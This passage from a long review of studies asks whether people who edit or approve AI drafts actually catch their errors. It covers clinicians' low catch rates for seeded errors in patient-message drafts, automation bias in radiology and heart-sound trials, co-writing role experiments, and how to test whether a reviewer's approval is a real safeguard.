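Making many edits isn't a sign of good judgement either. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compares people and language models as editors of translations. The human editors changed 52.2% of the segments they received, while the models changed between 87% and 99% of human drafts. The models were also somewhat more likely to rewrite freer phrasing than overly literal phrasing, so they often edited the wrong passages.

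Do and colleagues sorted edits by what they achieved, which is more informative than counting them. People deleted 664 descriptions from the poor drafts, and 83% of these repeated what a nearby description had already covered. Anyone could spot such repetition by reading the draft, without watching the video. Correcting the angle in the origami instructions changed only one number, but required comparing the text with the video.

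An edit can therefore be usefully judged by what the editor needed to know to make it. Replacing "adverse effect" with "side effect", shortening a sentence or removing a repeated one requires only the draft and a sense of style. These edits can make a letter clearer and kinder, and in a wedding vow they may be what matters most. But a doctor could make all of them without opening the patient's chart. To change the dose to suit his kidney function, or add a question about swollen lips, she must draw on the chart or her medical knowledge.

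Editors can add new content without checking anything. One participant in the audio description study changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce. Anyone who uses edits as evidence of judgement has to compare them with the source as well as the draft.

Even a well-founded correction says little about the sentences around it, as the participant who added the hiding character but didn't name her showed.

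## Whether clinicians catch the errors in AI drafts

Medicine offers the best test of whether people who edit AI drafts also catch the errors in them. AI drafts are common there, with more than 100 health systems using generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Researchers can agree in advance on what counts as an error, because a letter that tells a patient with signs of a blood clot to wait is wrong whoever wrote it. A licensed clinician also approves each document, and much depends on that approval. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes (programs that draft clinical notes from consultations), points out that the reassurance offered is a clinician's signature on every note.

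To test whether clinicians catch errors before signing AI drafts, researchers can place a known mistake, called a seeded error, in a draft. The catch rate is the share of erroneous drafts in which the clinician corrects the error before release.

### Four bad drafts out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington and showed them 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply to edit and send in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in a medication's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

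Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the average physician missed two-thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician fixed all four. Epocrates gives the range for each erroneous draft as 13 to 15 physicians who did not adequately fix the error, and 35% to 45% (seven to nine physicians) sent the draft without changing a word. Subtracting one from the other gives a third group:

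| What physicians did with each erroneous draft | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Sent it unedited | 7 to 9 |
| Edited it and left the error in | 4 to 8 |
| Fixed the error | 5 to 7 |

Between 11 and 13 physicians edited each of these drafts, and 38% to 64% of them, depending on the draft, fixed the error. For every draft, at least four physicians changed something and still sent the error. Fixing an error requires an edit, so an edit is some evidence that a physician checked the draft, but here it was weak evidence.

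Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy and 75% safe to use. That 75% was 15 people, and only one physician had fixed every error, so at least 14 of those who called the drafts safe had just sent one that still contained an error.

This small simulation could mislead in either direction. No real patients were involved, so the physicians may have read less carefully than usual. But they knew researchers would review their answers, and more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than a good system would. Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a more reliable system could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

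The catch rate also doesn't show how many of these mistakes the drafts caused. Some of the physicians might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without the draft.

### How often a draft is dangerous

The six radiation oncologists in the Boston study also rated the risk of sending each GPT-4 draft unedited. Chen and colleagues report that the physicians saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Some drafts had two raters, so these are shares of ratings, not of drafts. The hospital group Mass General Brigham adds in its own summary that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing.

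Most of the harmful drafts misjudged the urgency of the case, though their medical facts were generally sound. The blood clot and ketoacidosis errors in Biro and colleagues' test were of the same kind. Editing is least likely to remove this kind of error if the physician adopts the draft's view of the case. The oncologists seem to have done so, since their edited replies stayed close to the drafts in content. The oncology study had no deliberately planted errors, so it gives no catch rate. However, the physicians could recognise the problem when a survey asked about it, since they had identified some drafts as dangerous.

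### Why doctors leave a draft alone

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question got one answer written from scratch, one made by editing a GPT-4o draft, and one made by telling the model how to change its draft.

When they could edit directly, the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). One explained, "I edited only where there was strong disagreement." A draft told patients they could wash their hair after one week. He would have said two weeks, but left it because it was "not completely wrong". Another surgeon said such answers "can manipulate our thinking".

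The surgeons caught real errors. One changed the model's answer from no to yes on whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation. Another objected to the advice to fast for six hours, because the usual local anaesthetic requires only two. These corrections required knowledge of the operation. Much of the other editing was shortening, and deletions (39) outnumbered additions (14).

Other surgeons then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They judged the edited answers more accurate and complete than those written from scratch, which averaged only 90 characters, or about one sentence. They rated 7 of the edited answers "harmful", compared with 14 of the unaided ones. So lightly reviewing a good draft can produce better answers than a busy doctor writes alone.

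Time may partly explain why surgeons made so few edits. They took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when they had an AI draft to edit. But the drafts they changed took 50 seconds, so nearly all of the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged.

### What clinicians do with drafts in live use

In live use, clinicians have left most of what the software writes unsent, so the preceding account is incomplete.

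*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. A draft was available for 9,621 of their replies, and the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. In primary care, the figure was 15% for physicians and other prescribers and 44% for clinical pharmacists. Time spent on messages did not change significantly, but among the 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after, the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and work exhaustion also fell.

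*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 physicians in San Diego who received drafts that same summer with 70 who did not. The drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, but did not significantly change the time spent writing.

In the group that got drafts first, median reading time, which includes reading the patient's message, rose from 26 seconds to 31. The extra five seconds is barely enough to skim a 100-word draft, so the increase is weak evidence of more checking. A physician could still have checked the chart while writing.

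Two of the replies that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce clearly show clinical judgement. In one, the draft suggested an x-ray or physical therapy for a patient's sore elbow. The physician kept the draft's opening line about the patient's knee, then explained that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that she preferred to examine the elbow first. In the other, the draft offered to prescribe a new dose of a weight-loss drug. The physician kept the pleasantries, pointed out that the dose was fairly high, and asked what the patient thought about the side effects. These examples show that physicians sometimes reject a draft's advice, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose them.

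By default, the San Diego software also added a line to each of these replies saying that the physician had reviewed and edited the message, even if the physician had not read the draft.

Clinicians typically used few of the AI drafts in early pilots. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers one health system where clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts and another where they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% later. In the second system, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, which is about one in seven of the drafts they used if that figure and the 17.5% have the same base. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* and found low adoption in live pilots, a nearly universal need for edits, and inconsistent time savings.

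Clinicians sometimes ignore a draft for reasons other than its quality. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the AI drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the drafts made responses 7% faster.

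The Dutch hospital, where doctors started from 58% of drafts, is the main exception. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that when doctors kept more than a tenth of a draft, they kept 86% of its words on average. These doctors wrote faster than those who started again or deleted nearly everything, but they spent longer reading, which cancelled out the time saved. As in the story and pitch trials, people tended to keep either most of the AI's text or almost none of it.

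Most of these pilots used GPT-4 inside software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and better drafts are already available. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from a hospital-run system averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the hospital system's drafts to need much less editing. The low uptake in 2023 and 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how often clinicians will reject future drafts.

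### The Dartmouth estimate

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their clinicians, and warns that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. The clinicians in the study wrote their replies themselves, although the article reads as if physicians at Dartmouth had been editing AI drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues explain that they could not use the models on live messages because their hospital network had adopted few such tools. They trained the models on about 144,000 of the conversations, then tested the models' drafts against three sets of clinicians' replies, 700 in all.

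A second model estimated how much editing each draft would need by checking it against the clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence. The clinician would have to add any content missing from the draft and delete anything that wasn't in her reply. Even for the best commercial model, with instructions that listed the themes clinicians cover, only 20% of the draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft lacked 57% of what the clinician had written. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that the best drafts would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

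The low uptake in the pilots looks reasonable given these numbers, because a typical draft does not contain what the clinician wants to say. But the numbers measure any difference from what the clinician wants to say, whether or not it is an error, so a draft that gives sound advice in a different order of priority counts against the model just as a dangerous one does.

In one example from Dartmouth's article, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. According to the article, a physician "replaced" this suggestion by asking whether she could be pregnant. Given the study's design, the physician would have thought of that question without seeing the draft, so the comparison doesn't show whether the physician would still have asked it after reading a fluent paragraph about diet.

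Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, guesses that drafts will bring substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of them. That is a sensible goal for saving time, but a hospital that adopts it will probably have trouble telling whether physicians make few edits because the drafts are good or because nobody checked them.

### Radiologists

Radiologists have caught a much larger share of planted errors when they were asked to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 reports that contained omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80%.

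That is more than twice the catch rate of Biro and colleagues' physicians, but the two tests differ in the kinds of error as well as the instructions. Anyone who reads the text closely can spot a misspelled word, or a report that mentions the left lung in one line and the right in the next, but recognising ketoacidosis requires a diagnosis.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) comes closer to clinical practice. Radiologists completed each report from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft, and in half of the cases the draft contained one to three planted errors. Comparing the two conditions could separate the mistakes that drafts cause from those that radiologists make anyway. But the study was a pilot with only three radiologists, so it can't reliably estimate how often they catch errors in drafts.

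The comparison with unaided work matters because human reports have errors too. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study of chest x-rays in which raters noted missed findings in 18.5% of their readings of AI reports and 17.8% of their readings of radiologists' reports.

Larger experiments have tested short AI suggestions instead of whole drafts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It fell less among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

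*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed something. When the AI overlooked a cancer, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) dropped from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time with the faulty AI. This is the best evidence that an AI's omission can change where an expert looks, and it suggests that clinicians may also overlook swollen lips when a letter doesn't mention them.

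Clinicians can be more sceptical of software than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of getting the final decision right were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms and second readers dismissed a few cancers that it had correctly flagged.

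### Notes of a visit

A clinician who signs an AI-drafted visit note has an advantage over a doctor answering a message because she was at the visit. *One note in three* found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes it examined. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medication. Some notes of telephone consultations recorded what the patient had said as if it were a physical examination, although a clinician can't examine a patient's abdomen by telephone. The clinician should be able to spot that error from memory.

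The audit counts errors in the drafts but doesn't show which ones clinicians caught. Its count also depends on the method. Two AI models tried to refute every candidate error, and only 618 out of thousands survived. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit but 54% to 86% in others. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites one of the studies in which omissions dominate, where clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found a 3.45% omission rate and a 1.47% rate of invented content.

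A survey of the clinicians who sign AI drafts can show what goes wrong, but it counts only the errors they notice, so it can't show how many they miss. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for omissions, invented content and possible harm.

Some studies have measured how many omissions people find when they review text with the evidence in front of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites one in which clinicians with the source document beside the text found 50.4% of the omissions, and calls this an optimistic upper bound. In another, 12 radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the omissions that left a detectable gap in the wording, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

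### Rejecting a draft and still missing its errors

Clinicians can reject most drafts and still miss most of the errors in the ones they review. A doctor can see within seconds that a draft is too long, sounds too sugary, or tells everyone to book an appointment. Physicians in San Diego made complaints like these. But to see that a draft has missed ketoacidosis, she has to read the parent's message as if nobody had answered it yet.

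Rejecting drafts for their style does little for safety. Suppose 5 of every 100 drafts contain a dangerous error, and a doctor rejects 80 of the 100 because she dislikes the tone. If tone is unrelated to danger, the 20 she keeps will contain one dangerous draft on average, which is still 5%. The drafts she keeps are also the ones that read well. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher quoted in The Hospitalist, says AI systems "fill gaps with plausible-sounding language", which can hide omissions and make errors harder to catch.

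*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that physicians in Biro and colleagues' planted-error study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The evidence that omissions are the main problem is therefore weaker than it seems, even though nothing on the page points to them. Outdated vaccine advice reads as smoothly as current advice, so the reader needs outside knowledge to catch it, just as she does to notice an omission.

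The typo in the medication's name doesn't fit this explanation so well, because it was visible in the draft and at least 13 of the 20 physicians still left it uncorrected. Some of them may have skimmed, and might have caught the wrong name by reading more closely. But a physician could read every word of the reply about the stomach bug and still not think of diabetes. She might be more likely to think of it if she formed her own view of the child's symptoms before seeing the draft.

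## Where to place the person and when to show the draft

Anyone who sets up human-AI co-creation has to choose which step the person does, whether the software asks questions, makes suggestions or writes, and whether the person must commit to a view before seeing the software's output. Researchers have tested each choice in experiments, most of which measured creativity, ownership or effort. Only a few, mainly in medicine, measured how often people reached the right answer.

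### Planning, writing, reviewing or revising

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) split the writing of a short story into six stages: plan, write, review, revise, then review and revise again. Each contributor saw the writing prompt and the previous stage's output, and passed on their own. People did every stage of some stories, and GPT-4 Turbo did every stage of others. In the rest, people took one role and the AI did everything else. The experiment had 333 human writers and produced 427 drafts and revisions, which 227 other people rated for creativity from 1 to 7.

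People rated the AI's stories as more creative than the human ones, but the AI's stories closely resembled one another. All-AI chains averaged 5.10 for creativity and 0.19 for diversity, while all-human chains averaged 4.35 and 0.53. The researchers calculated diversity as 1 minus a story's average similarity in meaning to the other stories that the same arrangement produced from the same prompt. Two separate AI chains each produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

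| The person's role in an AI chain | Diversity of final stories | Change in diversity from first draft to final story |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.36 | Fell by 0.04 |
| Write | 0.28 | Fell by 0.08 |
| Review (twice) | 0.21 | No clear difference from all-AI chains at any stage |
| Revise (twice) | 0.40 | Rose by 0.23 |

Having a person plan, write or revise has a large effect on story diversity. A final story picked at random from chains with a person in any of these roles would have about a 95% chance or better of scoring higher for diversity than one from the all-AI chains. The difference between planning and revising is small enough that it could be due to chance, and revisers had two turns in each chain while planners had one.

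Creativity varied much less. Chains with human reviewers had the highest average (5.33) and chains with human revisers the lowest (4.54), but none of the mixed arrangements differed reliably from the all-AI chains or from each other. This is weak evidence that human revision makes stories less creative, though with only about two dozen chains per arrangement, the experiment could have missed a real drop.

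Human plans and human drafts produced first versions that were about equally diverse, but the plans had more lasting influence. The way the AI revises may explain this. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the AI's operations on story elements were rewording. In the all-human chains, people removed or transformed elements in about 22% of their operations. A plan consists mainly of characters and events, which the AI tends to keep while it changes the words around them. People who wrote the first draft had to work from an AI plan, so much of what they added was wording that the AI could later change.

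Reviewers had little influence because they could only comment, and the AI seldom took much of their advice. They also enjoyed the task less than writers did. This is a warning for institutions, because someone who can comment on a document but can't change or stop it lacks the causal power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for oversight.

The revisers could change anything, and they changed the AI's drafts drastically. People in many of the earlier experiments edited lightly, but Li and colleagues had told these participants to revise the story and add their own creativity, an instruction that a doctor working through her inbox doesn't have.

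Li and colleagues also calculated which role is best for someone who cares about both creativity and diversity. They put the two outcomes on a common scale and gave them weights that add up to 1. Reviewing was best when diversity's weight was below 0.20, planning when it was between 0.20 and 0.50, and revising when it was above 0.50. Writing was never best. The 0.20 boundary is uncertain because it depends on differences in creativity that may be due to chance.

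More diverse texts aren't necessarily more correct, however. If several doctors wrote to the man with the cough and one mistakenly told him to double his dose, that mistake would make their letters more diverse. In an experiment like this one, diversity is useful as a sign that something people contributed survived into the final text.

To plan a letter, the doctor might type "ask about swelling of the lips, offer a different tablet" and let the software write the rest. Li and colleagues' results suggest that both points would probably stay in the letter. She would still have to check anything the software added, and the plan would be only as good as her own judgement.

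### Questions, suggestions or a rewrite

The software can also respond to a person's idea in different ways. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to invent new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with one of three designs based on GPT-4.1. In all three designs, people first wrote down their own idea. Depending on the design, the AI then rewrote it, suggested improvements, or gave facts and analogies and asked questions that the person had to answer. Everyone could refine the result before submitting it, and four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas.

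| | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.34 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.38 | 4.99 | 50 |
| AI suggests | 2.78 | 0.33 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.38 | 5.71 | 60 |
| AI rewrites | 3.11 | 0.31 | 5.03 | 41 |

Ideas were better when the AI rewrote them (d = 0.55) or asked people questions (d = 0.36) than when people worked alone. But people who answered questions had more diverse ideas (d = 0.76) and felt more ownership of them (d = 0.57) than people whose ideas the AI rewrote, though they also had to work harder.

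Maier and colleagues read 20 conversations from each design to see what people had added. With the rewriting design, 90% of people accepted the AI's version without developing it further. With the questioning design, everyone developed their idea substantially or added a new one. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a personal security system after the AI mentioned that the cameras could see in low light and infrared.

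A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for university students, partly supports this. Questioning and rewriting again improved quality by almost the same amount (d = 0.49 and 0.50), and suggestions again did not. Questioning still led to more diversity than rewriting, but the difference was smaller (d = 0.39). It had no clear diversity advantage over a new design in which the AI led but people chose among its proposals in several steps. So the loss of diversity may come partly from doing everything in one step, not only from letting the AI lead.

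Users may not choose the design that keeps them most involved. In the gratitude-writing experiment, Bui and colleagues compared inline suggestions with an assistant that asked open questions when people stopped typing for 20 seconds. The questions better preserved people's sense that the writing was theirs, but people sometimes didn't notice the questions and rated the inline suggestions as more usable. An institution that picks software by asking staff which version they prefer could easily end up with the one that writes for them.

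Questions from the software might help with oversight, though these experiments didn't test that. A question about whether the man has any swelling would draw the doctor's attention to the missing information without giving her an answer to approve. But this works only if the software generates such a question, and the drafts that Seegmiller and colleagues studied rarely included questions about symptoms.

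### Comments tied to passages

The person can also write the document and have the AI comment on it. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that attaches each AI comment to the passage it concerns, much as a colleague would in a shared document. To compare it with a chat window, 22 university students each used both tools to revise average-quality exam essays written by other people, with eight minutes per essay. Some tasks concerned grammar, word choice and style, and others the structure of the argument.

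| | Chat window | Comments tied to passages |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, language tasks | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure tasks | 186 | 69 |
| Share of essay changed, language tasks | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 52 | 81 |
| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" (1–5) | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Students using the chat window often pasted in whole rewritten passages, including parts that needed no correction. One said, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." With comments tied to specific passages, the same student felt obliged to think about each change. On the structure tasks, though, students changed a similar share of the essay with either tool, so such comments mainly help with local corrections.

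Lou and colleagues say the revisions were of comparable quality, but they report no quality scores and no count of the errors students fixed. Smaller edits could mean the students chose more carefully, or that they dealt with the comments and ignored everything else. The AI can't comment on a problem it has missed, and a reviewer who has worked through 14 comments may feel she has finished.

This arrangement reverses the usual roles in a useful way. The doctor writes her own short reply and the software comments on it, so she is the first to decide what to cover and what to recommend. The software might remind her to explain that the cough is harmless, or to say when the patient should call. But she has to write the reply herself, and hospitals bought the software to avoid that work.

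### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

Doctors could use the AI's help without anchoring on it if they recorded their own answer first. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, because it makes people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such techniques reduced overreliance on AI compared with explaining the AI's advice, although people liked the most effective versions least.

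In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read x-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first may make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

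*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. In this trial, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

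The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had written its answers themselves and made them less accurate with each block of ten recordings. The answers were right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and never in the last. In the last block, the sound and the picture of the sound wave also came from different recordings, as a further clue that something was wrong.

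Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer gave no overall benefit. In the last block, people who answered first scored 52%, about what they would get by guessing between the two possible answers, while people who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Individual scores varied so much that this gap could be due to chance.

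Participants went wrong by abandoning reasonable first answers. Those answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the trial, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the answers people gave with the AI's help. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell even though the answers got no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

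This behaviour is more reasonable than it looks, because if an AI really is 96% accurate, a less accurate doctor should usually switch to its answer when they disagree. The participants' mistake was to keep believing the accuracy figure after it stopped being true, and recording their own answers did little to correct this. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for spotting such failures, since they can track the system's results across many patients.

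The trial was artificial. Real systems rarely decline from 90% to zero within an hour, and the only other information participants had about the patient was age group, sex and where the recording was made. The AI gave only one word, so they had no reasoning to inspect. A doctor who has noted "swelling?" before opening a draft could at least see that the draft doesn't mention it.

When the AI is usually right, the order seems to matter less. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage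 points higher than those who answered first.

That result doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, or slightly better, so following it closely was a good strategy on these cases. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found that doctors' answers influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's answers, but in a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. If a hospital wants a second opinion from software, it should record the doctor's view somewhere the software can't read it.

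People can also hold on to a wrong view after the AI offers the right one. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans without AI and misdiagnosed severe narrowing of the aortic valve 20.6% of the time. With an AI that flagged every severe case, their error rate fell only slightly. Most of the errors were in patients with severe narrowing but a low pressure difference across the valve. These errors persisted with the AI, and a rule that protects doctors' first impressions would not prevent them.

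These studies support recording a person's first view mainly as a way to find out what the AI changed, not as a safeguard by itself. It might work better with a rule about what happens next, such as sending serious disagreements to a colleague, but none of these trials tested such a rule.

### Whether results from creative work carry over to decisions

The clearest benefits so far come from stories and inventions, while the heart-sound trial tested a decision with a right answer. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a reason to consider these kinds of task separately. It combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). They also did worse by that measure when making decisions,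 but did significantly better when creating content.

When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. In a trial by Schlicker and colleagues, participants working with a 90% accurate AI scored only 81% in the first block. Once the AI became unreliable, they did worse than they had unaided.

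Results varied a lot around these averages, and most of the experiments were about decisions, so the finding about creative work is less certain. The models were also much weaker than today's. The second pattern matters more as models improve, because a person who overrules a very accurate system will often be wrong.

Writing a letter to a patient involves both creative work and a decision. Choosing the tone and explaining a side effect clearly are creative work, and a doctor and an AI may well do these better together. Whether the patient should stop taking his tablet is a decision. An arrangement that improves the letter's wording could leave the advice no better, or make it worse, so a hospital has to test the wording and the advice separately.

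Some reports are repetitive enough for a hospital to compare AI drafts directly with human ones. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists reviewed drafts of heart-scan reports. The AI's drafts were no worse than human drafts by the trial's standard, and the cardiologists couldn't tell which were which. This is good evidence for letting AI write the first draft of such reports, but it doesn't show that the cardiologists would catch the AI's rare serious errors. Since the drafts look the same, they can't simply read the AI's more carefully.

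### Machine-written code

Programmers increasingly describe what they want, let an AI write the code, and then review it. Li and colleagues suggest that the human reviewer role may suit this work because quality and consistency matter more in code than diversity does. This is speculation, since their experiment involved only stories. Their reviewers also had little effect on what the AI wrote next, so a programmer who can reject the code outright has much more power than they did.

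A person reviewing code can overlook a missing security check as easily as one reviewing a letter can overlook a missing question about swollen lips.

Code has the advantage that a computer can run it. Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £100 or more. Before asking the AI for the code, the programmer writes a test to check that an order of exactly £100 has no delivery charge. If the AI's code gives free delivery only above £100, the test fails, however convincing the code looks. Like the participants in the heart-sound trial, she has recorded her own view first, but here the computer makes the comparison, and she can't abandon her view without deleting the test.

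Tests check only what someone thought to specify. If the programmer lets the AI write the tests as well, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. So her attention is probably most useful at the start, when she decides what the program must do and must never do, and later on whatever the tests can't check.

### Choosing an arrangement

The recommendations below are for someone setting up the work. Evidence about creativity or ownership is a weak guide to whether people will catch errors.

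| Type of work | Recommended arrangement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, adverts and other work that needs variety | The person writes the plan and the AI writes from it. If the person revises instead, let no AI edit the text afterwards. | Moderate. Li and colleagues found large effects on diversity, but with amateur writers and one older model. |
| New ideas and products | The AI asks questions and the person develops the idea. Let the AI rewrite it if only the quality of each idea matters. | Fairly strong for quality and ownership, from two experiments with 1,126 people. Mixed for diversity. |
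| Correcting the language of a person's own text | The AI attaches comments to passages, and the person makes the changes. | Moderate for smaller edits, from 22 students. No evidence on errors caught. |
| Letters and reports that contain a judgement | The person notes the main matters and the recommendation before seeing a draft, keeps the note hidden from the AI, and compares the two. | Weak. The note shows what changed, but people may still abandon a correct view. |
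| Diagnoses and other choices with a right answer | Choose the order by testing it on local cases, and have someone other than the user track the AI's accuracy. | Moderate that order alone is not a safeguard. The case for separate tracking is mostly reasoning. |
| Routine reports where AI drafts have matched human ones | The AI drafts and a specialist reviews. | Promising for speed and average quality, from one trial of heart-scan reports. Unknown for rare errors. |
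| Machine-written code | The person writes the specification and key tests before the AI writes the code, then reviews what the tests can't cover. | Weak. This rests on how code works and on a comparison with planning stories. |

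## How to test whether a reviewer's approval means anything

A doctor's approval of AI drafts is a safeguard only if she would refuse to send a bad one. Her signature on a sound letter doesn't show that she would, because a colleague who never reads the drafts would have signed it too. To find out, a hospital has to give her drafts it knows are bad and see whether she sends them.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have had training, whether they know that people tend to trust AI too much, and whether the system has a stop button. It is easy to complete, but an organisation could tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors. A test shows whether reviewers detect and override bad output, but it takes expertise to design, its results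 may not apply in other settings, and someone has to decide when to repeat it.

### A test with known errors

A hospital that uses AI to draft replies to patients could run the test like this:

1. List the errors that matter, starting with those that could seriously harm a patient.
2. Collect realistic drafts, and have two clinicians check each one against the chart until they agree that it is sound.
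3. Put one known error into some of the drafts and leave the others alone. Keep the verified version of each.
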